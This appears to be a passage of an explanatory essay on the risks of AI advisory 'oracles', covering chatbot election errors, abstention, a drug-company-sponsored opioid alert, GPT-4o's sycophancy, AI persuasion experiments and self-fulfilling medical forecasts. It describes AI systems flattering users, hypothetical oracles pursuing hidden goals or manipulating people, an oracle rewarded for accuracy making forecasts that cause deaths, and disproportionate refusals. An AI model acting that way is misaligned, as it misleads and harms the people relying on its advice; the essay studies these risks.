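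Inspecting a model's rules is a safeguard only when the reader knows enough to recognize a misleading one. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they all learn that asthma makes pneumonia worse. If the model had instead linked some little-studied blood protein to lower risk, they might well have taken it for a discovery. People would consult a very capable oracle mostly on questions they could not answer themselves, where they would be least likely to notice a misleading rule.

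### When conditions change

Dataset shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people use it on. It can happen when software is used in a new place, or when conditions change where it is already in use.

Google's eye-screening system ran into the first problem in Thailand in 2018 and 2019. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness, and it had done about as well as specialists in tests on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed nurses using it at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Many of the clinics had no room they could darken, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images without grading them. Nurses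 had to refer those patients to a specialist elsewhere even when they thought the eye looked healthy, and the visit could mean a long trip and a day off work.

An out-of-date fact is harder to recognise than the poor photographs the system was built to detect, because nothing about the fact looks unusual. Many facts about voting in the United States go out of date. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, explains that the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next.

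Before the November 2026 midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers on how to vote contained a factual error or outdated information. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

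Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of these errors. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, argued that AI systems that cannot get simple facts right should not be supplying them. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which Claude's maker, Anthropic, published twelve days before these results came out, describes safeguards that direct people to accurate voting information. It also reports that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app, or one in 200. That share is small, but a voter who misses a registration deadline must wait until the next election to vote.

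*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports similar problems in another study, where nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. That figure is higher partly because it includes omissions, while the 13.9% covers only errors in what the systems stated.

Searching the web gives a system newer evidence, but the system still has to work out which of it is true. The systems in the nonprofit's test already cited about ten sources per answer, so old training data cannot fully explain their errors. The web also contains pages about past elections and pages with false information. In the Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. Errors often came from inaccurate websites that also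 seemed to be partly AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged supplies of trusted election data, but this did not prevent significant errors.

### Abstention and its price

Abstention is a system's refusal to answer when its evidence is too weak or the answer is too risky. The Thai screening system abstained each time it rejected a photograph. When a system should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

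Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If the system has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is better than zero only when

p > c ÷ (1 + c).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If there is no penalty, it should always guess, so designers who score an oracle only by how many questions it gets right are training it to guess.

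The rule also works only if the system's estimate of p is sound, and gaps in the evidence can make it unsound. A blurred photograph looks unlike the training images, so software can learn to detect it. A pneumonia patient with asthma looks like hundreds of others in the records, nearly all of whom survived, so the model's confidence would be high and it would answer. Abstention therefore protects much better against unfamiliar cases than against familiar cases with distorted outcomes. Voting deadlines fall between the two, because a system may have evidence that deadlines change even when it has none that a particular deadline has moved.

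Caution has a downside even when it works, as the program that learned the asthma rule illustrates. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used it to sort 4,352 pneumonia patients into low and high risk. When no rule covered a patient, or the rules tied, it chose "high risk", which in practice would mean admitting the patient to hospital. The researchers then raised the penalty for calling a patient low risk when that patient died.

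| Penalty for wrongly calling a patient low risk (wrongly calling one high risk = 1) | Share of patients called low risk | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 67% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 35% | 1.0% |
| 80 | 7% | 0.3% |

The project's clinicians thought a death rate of about 1% among patients called low risk would be acceptable. To reach it, the program had to class 65% of patients as high risk, although 85% of that group survived. Its overall accuracy was then 45%, half the 90% it achieved in the top row. Anyone choosing the most accurate version would have picked the one that called almost everybody low risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. Because all these patients were in hospital, the 1% may also underestimate the death rate for patients at home.

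Refusals can also affect some people more than others. In the chatbot test that Gardner describes, 32% of voting questions in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Some of these may have been sensible refusals and others breakdowns, but either way Spanish speakers more often had to look elsewhere for an answer.

AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues released in 2025, is a common test of how well current language models judge when to abstain. According to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), it includes questions that omit necessary information, rest on a false premise, have several possible meanings, ask for a subjective judgment, have no known answer, or have an answer that has changed since training. It mixes these with answerable questions so that a model cannot do well by refusing everything.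 A model that always refused would have been wrong on 55% of the 8,220 questions used in that paper.

Models have so far been poor at abstaining when they lack the information to answer. According to *EARS* (2026), a paper on abstention in teams of AI agents, AbstentionBench found that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested models that were at the frontier as of May 2026 on questions that lacked necessary information. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions, although they did very well on questions they could solve. Newer models may do better.

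The same paper found that a model may recognise in its reasoning that a question lacks something, then give a definite answer anyway. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, improved two open models, but they still gave unsupported answers to many such questions. Discouraging the extra reasoning may help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for reasoning efficiently made them abstain more appropriately. This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the problem comes from what developers reward in training, which they can change.

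These studies differ in what they count as abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trains its model to write "I don't know" and counts only those exact words from that model. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* has another language model judge each response and tells it not to count a single answer without any disclaimer. Under this looser standard, an answer with a warning could count as an abstention. But a voter who is given the wrong deadline and advised to check with the county may never check.

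## Advice shaped by someone's interest

Some bad advice suits somebody, unlike the outdated deadline a chatbot gave a voter, which helped no one. It may suit a third party, such as a drug company that pays to have its products suggested, or the user, who enjoys being told they are right. People who worry about oracles mostly fear advice that suits the system itself, because it has acquired a goal and chooses its answers to achieve it.

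There is good evidence that deployed advisers have favoured third parties that paid, and that they have flattered their users. There seems to be no well-documented case of a deployed adviser slanting its answers to serve a goal of its own.

### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors free software for keeping medical records. It made some of its money by charging drug companies for alerts in the software. Like other decision-support alerts, these appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open and suggested a test, an assessment or a form to fill in.

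In January 2020 Practice Fusion admitted that it had taken a kickback to create an alert meant to increase opioid sales. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which the company accepted as true, describes the deal in detail but calls the buyer "Pharma Co. X", which was Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. According to *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Vermont, Purdue pleaded guilty that November, and its chairman admitted that one purpose of the alert was to increase sales.

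Practice Fusion and Purdue began talking in 2013. Early on, they considered screening patients for a history of substance abuse before long-term opioid treatment, which might have done some good, but they dropped the idea. By March 2015 doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered Purdue an alert that could counteract this. In its slides, Practice Fusion based the alert on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. One objective was to reach patients who had never taken an opioid.

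Practice Fusion's director of national accounts then forecast that Purdue would gain 2,777 additional patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in additional opioid revenue, a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. Practice Fusion knew it was illegal to sell alerts on the basis of such returns. The director told colleagues to leave the figures out of the written proposal and present them to Purdue in person.

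Purdue's marketing staff also helped design the alert. In January 2016 one of them asked for a box that doctors could tick to record that they had started an extended-release opioid, hoping it would prompt doctors to think again about changing the treatment. Practice Fusion's next draft listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who lacked experience treating pain, approved the change.

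Under the contract, which took effect on 1 March 2016, Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, or $959,700 in all. The contract also stated that the project would follow national guidelines. Two weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain, advising doctors to prefer other treatments and to start any opioid treatment with the immediate-release kind. Staff at both companies read the guideline and left its recommendations out of the alert.

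The alert, which went live that July, had three stages. One message encouraged the doctor to record the patient's pain on a scale from zero to ten. If the patient had scored four or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, another message suggested a longer pain questionnaire. The last message told the doctor to make a follow-up plan and offered a menu of nine entries. These were in alphabetical order, from "adjuvant" drugs (such as creams) to surgery, and the sixth was opioid therapy, including extended-release opioids.

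The menu was biased by what it left out and by which doctors saw it, although nothing on it was false. It presented extended-release opioids as equal to the other options, to doctors whose patients had moderate pain or had never taken an opioid. The drug's label limited it to severe pain that other treatments could not control. Still, opioids are a recognised treatment for pain, and an honest programmer might have sorted the list in the same way. Doctors also kept full authority over every prescription and could choose another entry or ignore the message. The FDA's criteria for advisory software call for a doctor to review the basis of each recommendation, but a doctor reviewing this one would have found a list of ordinary treatments and no sign of the sales forecast.

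### What the alert did to prescribing

The alert appeared more than 230 million times before Practice Fusion removed it in the spring of 2019. In December 2016 the company told Purdue that doctors were shifting from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The same presentation showed that extended-release opioids had done the least to reduce pain of the drug types compared, with only 39% of patients reporting an improvement. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the programme, but it ran for over two more years.

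According to the U.S. Department of Justice, doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the alerts caused the difference, because doctors who treat more people in pain would both see more alerts about pain and prescribe more painkillers.

Li and Zhou (2025) made a better comparison in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*. They followed 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software before the alert existed, along with doctors in the same areas and specialties who used other companies' software. They counted each doctor's yearly Medicare claims for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's products.

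| Average yearly claims per doctor | 2013–2015, before the alert | 2016–2018, alert active | 2019–2021, mostly after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Claims fell in both groups as opioids came under tighter control. Between the first two periods, they fell by 2.5 per doctor among Practice Fusion's users and by 3.6 among the others, so the alert seems to have slowed the decline by about 1.1 claims. After adjusting for differences in patients and location, Li and Zhou estimated the effect at 5.9%, or about 0.8 claims a year. They found no significant effect on short-acting opioids, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because Practice Fusion's customers were more willing to prescribe opioids in general.

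The effect was larger after the alert had gone, at 11.6% in 2019–2021. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit. Continued demand from addicted patients could also explain it, but the effect was at least as large among doctors who had moved to a different city, whose patients would mostly have been new. The effect was smaller in states where the public had paid more attention to the Practice Fusion settlement, so publicity may help doctors unlearn the habit.

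These estimates assume that prescribing in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the alert. That becomes harder to defend over time. Li and Zhou found that the average effect for 2017–2021 stayed statistically significant at the 5% level as long as unrelated drift between the groups from one year to the next was no more than three quarters of the largest drift before the alert. This is reasonable support for an effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

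Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, about $26 million of it in criminal fines and forfeiture and the rest in civil settlements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the civil settlements also covered thirteen other alerts that drug companies had allegedly sponsored. No court has ruled on those allegations. The agreement required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before Practice Fusion could use it.

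Practice Fusion's alert only gave advice, and that limit did not prevent this harm. An oracle's owner could sell influence over its answers in the same way, and would have more opportunity to do so because people would consult the oracle on far more than pain. A check on who pays for the answers, like the one in the settlement, would address this risk more directly than limits on what the system can do.

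### Advice that pleases the person asking

Practice Fusion's staff knew what they were selling, but a model can develop sycophancy, a tendency to say what the user wants to hear, without anyone intending it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

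The sycophancy came from how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, a model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

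A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has the remaining weight, 1 − w, the total scores are:

frank answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. If two changes each raise w by 0.2 from zero, the frank answer stays ahead when developers test either one separately, so both look harmless. Combined, they raise w to 0.4, and training begins to reward flattery. The real update was more complicated, but OpenAI's early assessment was also that changes that had each looked beneficial may have led to flattery when combined.

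OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have revealed excessive flattery, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably encouraged the flattery in training. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the new version because users had reacted well. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such concerns block future launches, even when test results looked good.

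### What flattering advice does to people

The withdrawn update was an extreme case of a common tendency to side with users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports that 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

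Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own life and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of chat. The model endorsed the actions of some participants but not others. Those who received endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. The drop in willingness to repair the relationship was at least twice as large in both. The rise in feeling right was also at least twice as large in one of them, and was 43% in the other. In messages to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

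The participants rated the flattering advice as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trains on ratings, or measures success by how many users return, therefore has a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

The comparison used one version of the model that approved of what people had done and one that disapproved, with no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the effect of criticism. The researchers say that participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The study also measured intentions straight after the advice, and those intentions may not last. The models tested are older than the ones now on sale.

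The experiments are still relevant to oracles, although designers often picture oracles as dry and impersonal. Using a machine-like tone or telling people that the advice came from an AI did not reduce flattery's effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to make amends, although they trusted the advice less when told it came from an AI. Flattery had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Flattery from an oracle known for neutrality could therefore do more harm than flattery from a chatbot seen as a friendly companion.

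Simple decision-support systems are largely immune to sycophancy. Epic's sepsis model has no information about what the nurse hopes to see, so it cannot adjust the score to please them. Sycophancy requires some model of the reader, and an oracle that takes questions in ordinary language would learn a good deal about its readers from their phrasing. LawZero intends to avoid the problem by training its predictor only to match a fixed set of data, so that users' reactions never affect the reward.

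### Goals of the system's own

LawZero also links flattery to the more serious danger of hidden goals. It argues that training a model to please amounts to training it to "care" about the consequences of its answers, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence what the model produces. Such a model might develop goals that nobody intended.

On this view the GPT-4o update was a mild case of the same problem, because training had shaped the model's answers around the reactions they would get. A manipulative oracle would still be very different. Flattery is rewarded within a single conversation, whereas such an oracle would have to choose its answers to serve a hidden, longer-term aim, perhaps across many users with unrelated questions. Neither the update nor the experiments provide evidence of such planning. They do show that training can give a system's advice a slant that its developers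 neither wanted nor noticed before release.

The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance. Investigators could prove the purpose of Practice Fusion's alert because its employees had written emails, slides and a spreadsheet. A model that acquired a goal in training would leave no such documents, and each of its answers might look as ordinary as a menu of pain treatments. A comparison like Li and Zhou's could reveal a slant only if somebody knew which outcome to measure and had a similar group of people who had not used the model. If everyone consulted a single oracle, no such group would exist.

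### How far answers alone can move people

The harm a manipulative oracle could do depends partly on how strongly its answers could influence people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured this in experiments with 6,923 people. In most experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

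In the two main experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points more than the control chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points in a later experiment. When 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and tried again, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance.

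The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it supplied. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion more closely than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

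This supports the fear of a manipulative oracle. The most persuasive part of its answers would be the information it exists to supply, and removing emotional appeals would leave that part in place. A further experiment found that the AI also influenced people's behaviour. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

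Other results from the same experiments make the danger look more limited. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants had chosen to take part in online studies, and many people would not sit through a 14-minute argument with a chatbot. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the experiments provide no evidence that it would try on its own. Limiting the length and speed of an oracle's answers would be an easy precaution, but the oracle would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater.

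An oracle with a hidden agenda would have to be more discreet than the AI in these experiments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against its users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, which was barely distinguishable from zero. There was no clear sign that the effect grew during that time. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved opinion about ten times as much.

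This is good evidence against the idea that an AI could steadily shift its users' opinions without their noticing. An oracle would probably have to argue openly to change minds, and its users would then at least know that it was taking a side. However, a chatbot that argues only when a subject comes up may have few chances to persuade people, and a system that people consulted about every political question would have many more. Even a shift of one point could decide a close election if most voters used the same system.

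Measuring people's opinions may also miss the effect of slanted advice. Practice Fusion's alert could influence prescriptions without changing what doctors believed about opioids, because it showed them an extra option while they were choosing a treatment. The effect on each doctor was small, at about 0.8 additional claims for long-acting opioids a year, but this adds up to more than 4,000 claims a year across the 5,401 doctors in Li and Zhou's study. People who consult an oracle would often be about to make a decision too, and a slight slant in its answers could affect many of those decisions without changing anyone's opinions.

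## Predictions that change their own outcome

An answer can influence what happens even when nobody has slanted it. Suppose a respected analyst honestly predicts that a bank will fail. Customers withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because they did. A prediction is performative if it changes the chance of what it predicts because people act on it. The analyst's prediction was self-fulfilling, since it made the failure more likely. A self-defeating prediction makes the predicted event less likely. For example, a woman whose genetic test shows a high risk of breast cancer may have both breasts removed, and will then probably never get the disease. A weather forecast is not performative, because rain does not depend on what people expect.

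A self-fulfilling prediction can be wrong when someone makes it and still come true, so the outcome does not expose the error as it usually would. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) imagines two coma patients, Avery and Blake, whose doctors expect a poor outcome and withdraw life support. Both patients die. Avery would have died anyway, but Blake would have recovered. The forecast looks correct in both cases, so Blake's doctors cannot learn from their mistake. Although only Blake's forecast changed whether the patient lived, Mertens calls both forecasts self-fulfilling because withdrawing treatment caused both deaths and it may be impossible to tell the cases apart afterwards.

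### How a harmful model can get a better score

Developers often check a deployed model by seeing whether its AUROC has held up. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can pass this check while harming patients. In their main example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to keep it for patients likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all.

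The example has no figures, but some invented ones show how it works. Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (before the model) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing (the model's rule) | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Only fast-growing (the opposite rule) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |

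Before the model is used, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 3,600 of them, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,800, both patients had the same kind of tumour and the same score, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) ÷ 10,000 = 0.60. Under the model's rule, there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, or 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 4,800 of them correctly and ties on 4,000, so the AUROC is 6,800 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.71.

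Twenty more patients have died, and their deaths have improved the model's score. Patients with fast-growing tumours already had worse prospects, and withholding treatment from them widened the gap between the two groups, which made patients easier to rank. The opposite rule would have kept all 100 survivors alive and spared the 100 patients with slower-growing tumours the side effects of treatment, but the model's AUROC would have been lower.

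The proof covers a deliberately simple case in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature, here whether the tumour grows fast. Doctors previously treated either everybody or nobody. They now treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group gets the treatment and the other does not. The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. If the AUROC rises, that group has improved if it had the better outlook, or deteriorated if it had the worse one.

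| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

A rising AUROC therefore means harm in two of the four situations and benefit in the other two. This holds however accurate the model was on old records.

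Hospitals seldom treat everyone alike, and most real models use many features, so we can't infer from the proof how often harmful models pass the check. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful models kept or improved their AUROC even without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases it rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do sometimes ration treatment as in the example. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

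### What it means when calibration holds

Calibration is more sensitive to such changes. The radiotherapy model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, and after deployment only 20% of them survived, so a check of calibration would have shown that something had changed. For each group of patients,

change in survival rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival.

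For the fast-growing tumours, this is −1 × 20 percentage points, a fall of 20 points. A model that was well calibrated on past patients stays well calibrated after deployment only if this product is zero for every group. That happens when doctors treat the group as before, or when the treatment they changed has no effect on the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed the outcome it predicts. The 2023 preprint of the paper contains the full proof.

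van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is a little too strong. If the hospital had used the same predictions to treat only the fast-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. It would also have saved 100 people from a pointless treatment. The theorem covers only the predicted outcome, so a model can still be useful by reducing side effects or costs.

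A hospital that finds its model poorly calibrated will often refit it to data from recent patients. Here the refitted model would give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival. The hospital would see even less reason to treat them, and their survival rate would stay at 20%. From then on the model would pass every calibration check, provided nothing else changed, and the 20 avoidable deaths in every 100 patients would appear to result from the disease rather than from the lack of treatment.

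### Forecasts of death in intensive care

Intensive care is especially prone to this problem because a forecast of death can lead doctors to withhold or withdraw the treatment that keeps a patient alive. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so the hospital does not offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, gives a 9% chance of survival to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital withholds ECMO from such patients, and they die. When developers retrain the model on records from 2020 to 2025, its forecast for these patients falls to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough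 in the meantime to save some of them, but the hospital's records would not show it.

An oracle rewarded for matching what later happened would have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose patients never survive without ECMO. If the oracle forecast a 0% chance of survival, doctors would withhold ECMO and the patient would die, making the forecast correct. A forecast of 10% or more would get the patient treated, but the outcome would then be uncertain, so the oracle's expected score would be lower. The oracle would therefore score best by giving the forecast that led to the patient's death, even if it had no goal beyond accuracy. Some oracle designs try to remove this incentive, for example by rewarding the system only when nobody reads its answer.

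The complete loop, from a model's forecast to a death and then to a more pessimistic model, is still hypothetical in this literature. There is better evidence for parts of it, including that forecasts of death can change treatment. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial covering 20,506 people with cancer. Their clinicians received a model's forecasts of death, along with prompts to talk to high-risk patients about what they wanted from their care. Such conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5% of high-risk visits, and the use of cancer drugs near the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. That may well have been what the patients wanted. The results do not establish whether anyone died sooner, and they cannot separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the prompts.

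There is also evidence that doctors' forecasts may have helped cause some of the deaths in medical records. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 people at one centre who were in a coma after doctors restarted their hearts. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, while 340 died of brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Nobody could know how many of them would have recovered with more treatment.

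Thirty-eight international experts estimated these patients' chances of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, with three or four experts reviewing each case. At least one expert put the chance at 1% or more in 913 cases (64%), and every expert reviewing the case did so in 227 (16%). At least one put it at 10% or more in only 203 cases, and every reviewer did so in only 18.

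These are opinions, and there is no outcome to check them against. The experts knew that the patients had died, and they had learned from a system in which many patients die after a poor forecast. They did recognise a good outlook in 30 patients who had recovered, which suggests that they were not pessimistic about every patient. The evidence is consistent with a few patients like Blake among many like Avery.

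The observed recovery rate was 26%. Counting all the uncertain cases as possible recoveries would raise it to 86%, but the true figure is probably much closer to 26%. Even a few deaths among patients who could have recovered could distort a model's training data, because a model trained on these records would learn from every death as if recovery had been impossible.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that an earlier forecast may have influenced. Developers could also look for patients whose doctors had no access to the forecasts or continued treatment despite them. These steps should help, but they require hospitals to record who saw each forecast and what they did about it. Patients whose doctors continue treatment despite a bleak forecast may also be healthier than their records show.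 If every hospital used the same model, there would be few patients whose outcomes it had not influenced.

Prince and colleagues still favour using AI in these decisions, provided it is regulated and doctors or courts have the final say. They point out that doctors already have to judge when treatment is hopeless, and that these judgments are often inaccurate. A better forecast could save patients whom a pessimistic doctor would have given up on. But a model trained on the outcomes of that doctor's decisions may produce forecasts that are just as pessimistic.

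### Useful warnings that look wrong

Most medical warnings are meant to prevent the outcome they predict. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If staff respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure may never fall, and the warning will then be recorded as a false alarm.

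Suppose 100 patients get a high score from such a model and another 100 get a low one. If staff never see the scores, blood pressure falls in 40 of the high-scoring patients and 10 of the low-scoring ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. If staff act on the warnings, it falls in only 15 of the high-scoring patients and still in 10 of the low-scoring ones. The model has helped prevent half of all cases, but its positive predictive value drops from 40% to 15% and its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.56. A manager who looked only at those two measures might switch the model off.

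Refitting the model could also do damage. The new version would learn that high-scoring patients have only a 15% risk, because the records include the benefit of early treatment. If staff then became less watchful, the risk could climb back towards 40%. The asthma rule arose from successful treatment in the same way.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may shed new light on results such as the Epic sepsis model's low AUROC at Michigan. That is possible, but they give no evidence that warnings prevented sepsis there. The difference between Epic's definition of sepsis and the one the Michigan researchers used is a simpler explanation.

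A trial in Taiwan provides better evidence that a warning can help prevent the outcome it predicts. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a model that uses electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict death. The trial covered 15,965 patients and randomized whose doctors received the model's warnings. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. Nearly all the benefit was among patients the model rated high-risk, who received more intensive care when their doctors got a warning. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, puts the difference in that group at about seven lives per 100 patients.

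Anyone who checked the forecasts only against deaths in the warning group would have concluded that the model overestimated the danger. Deaths among the patients without warnings showed how many to expect in the warning group if no warnings had been given.

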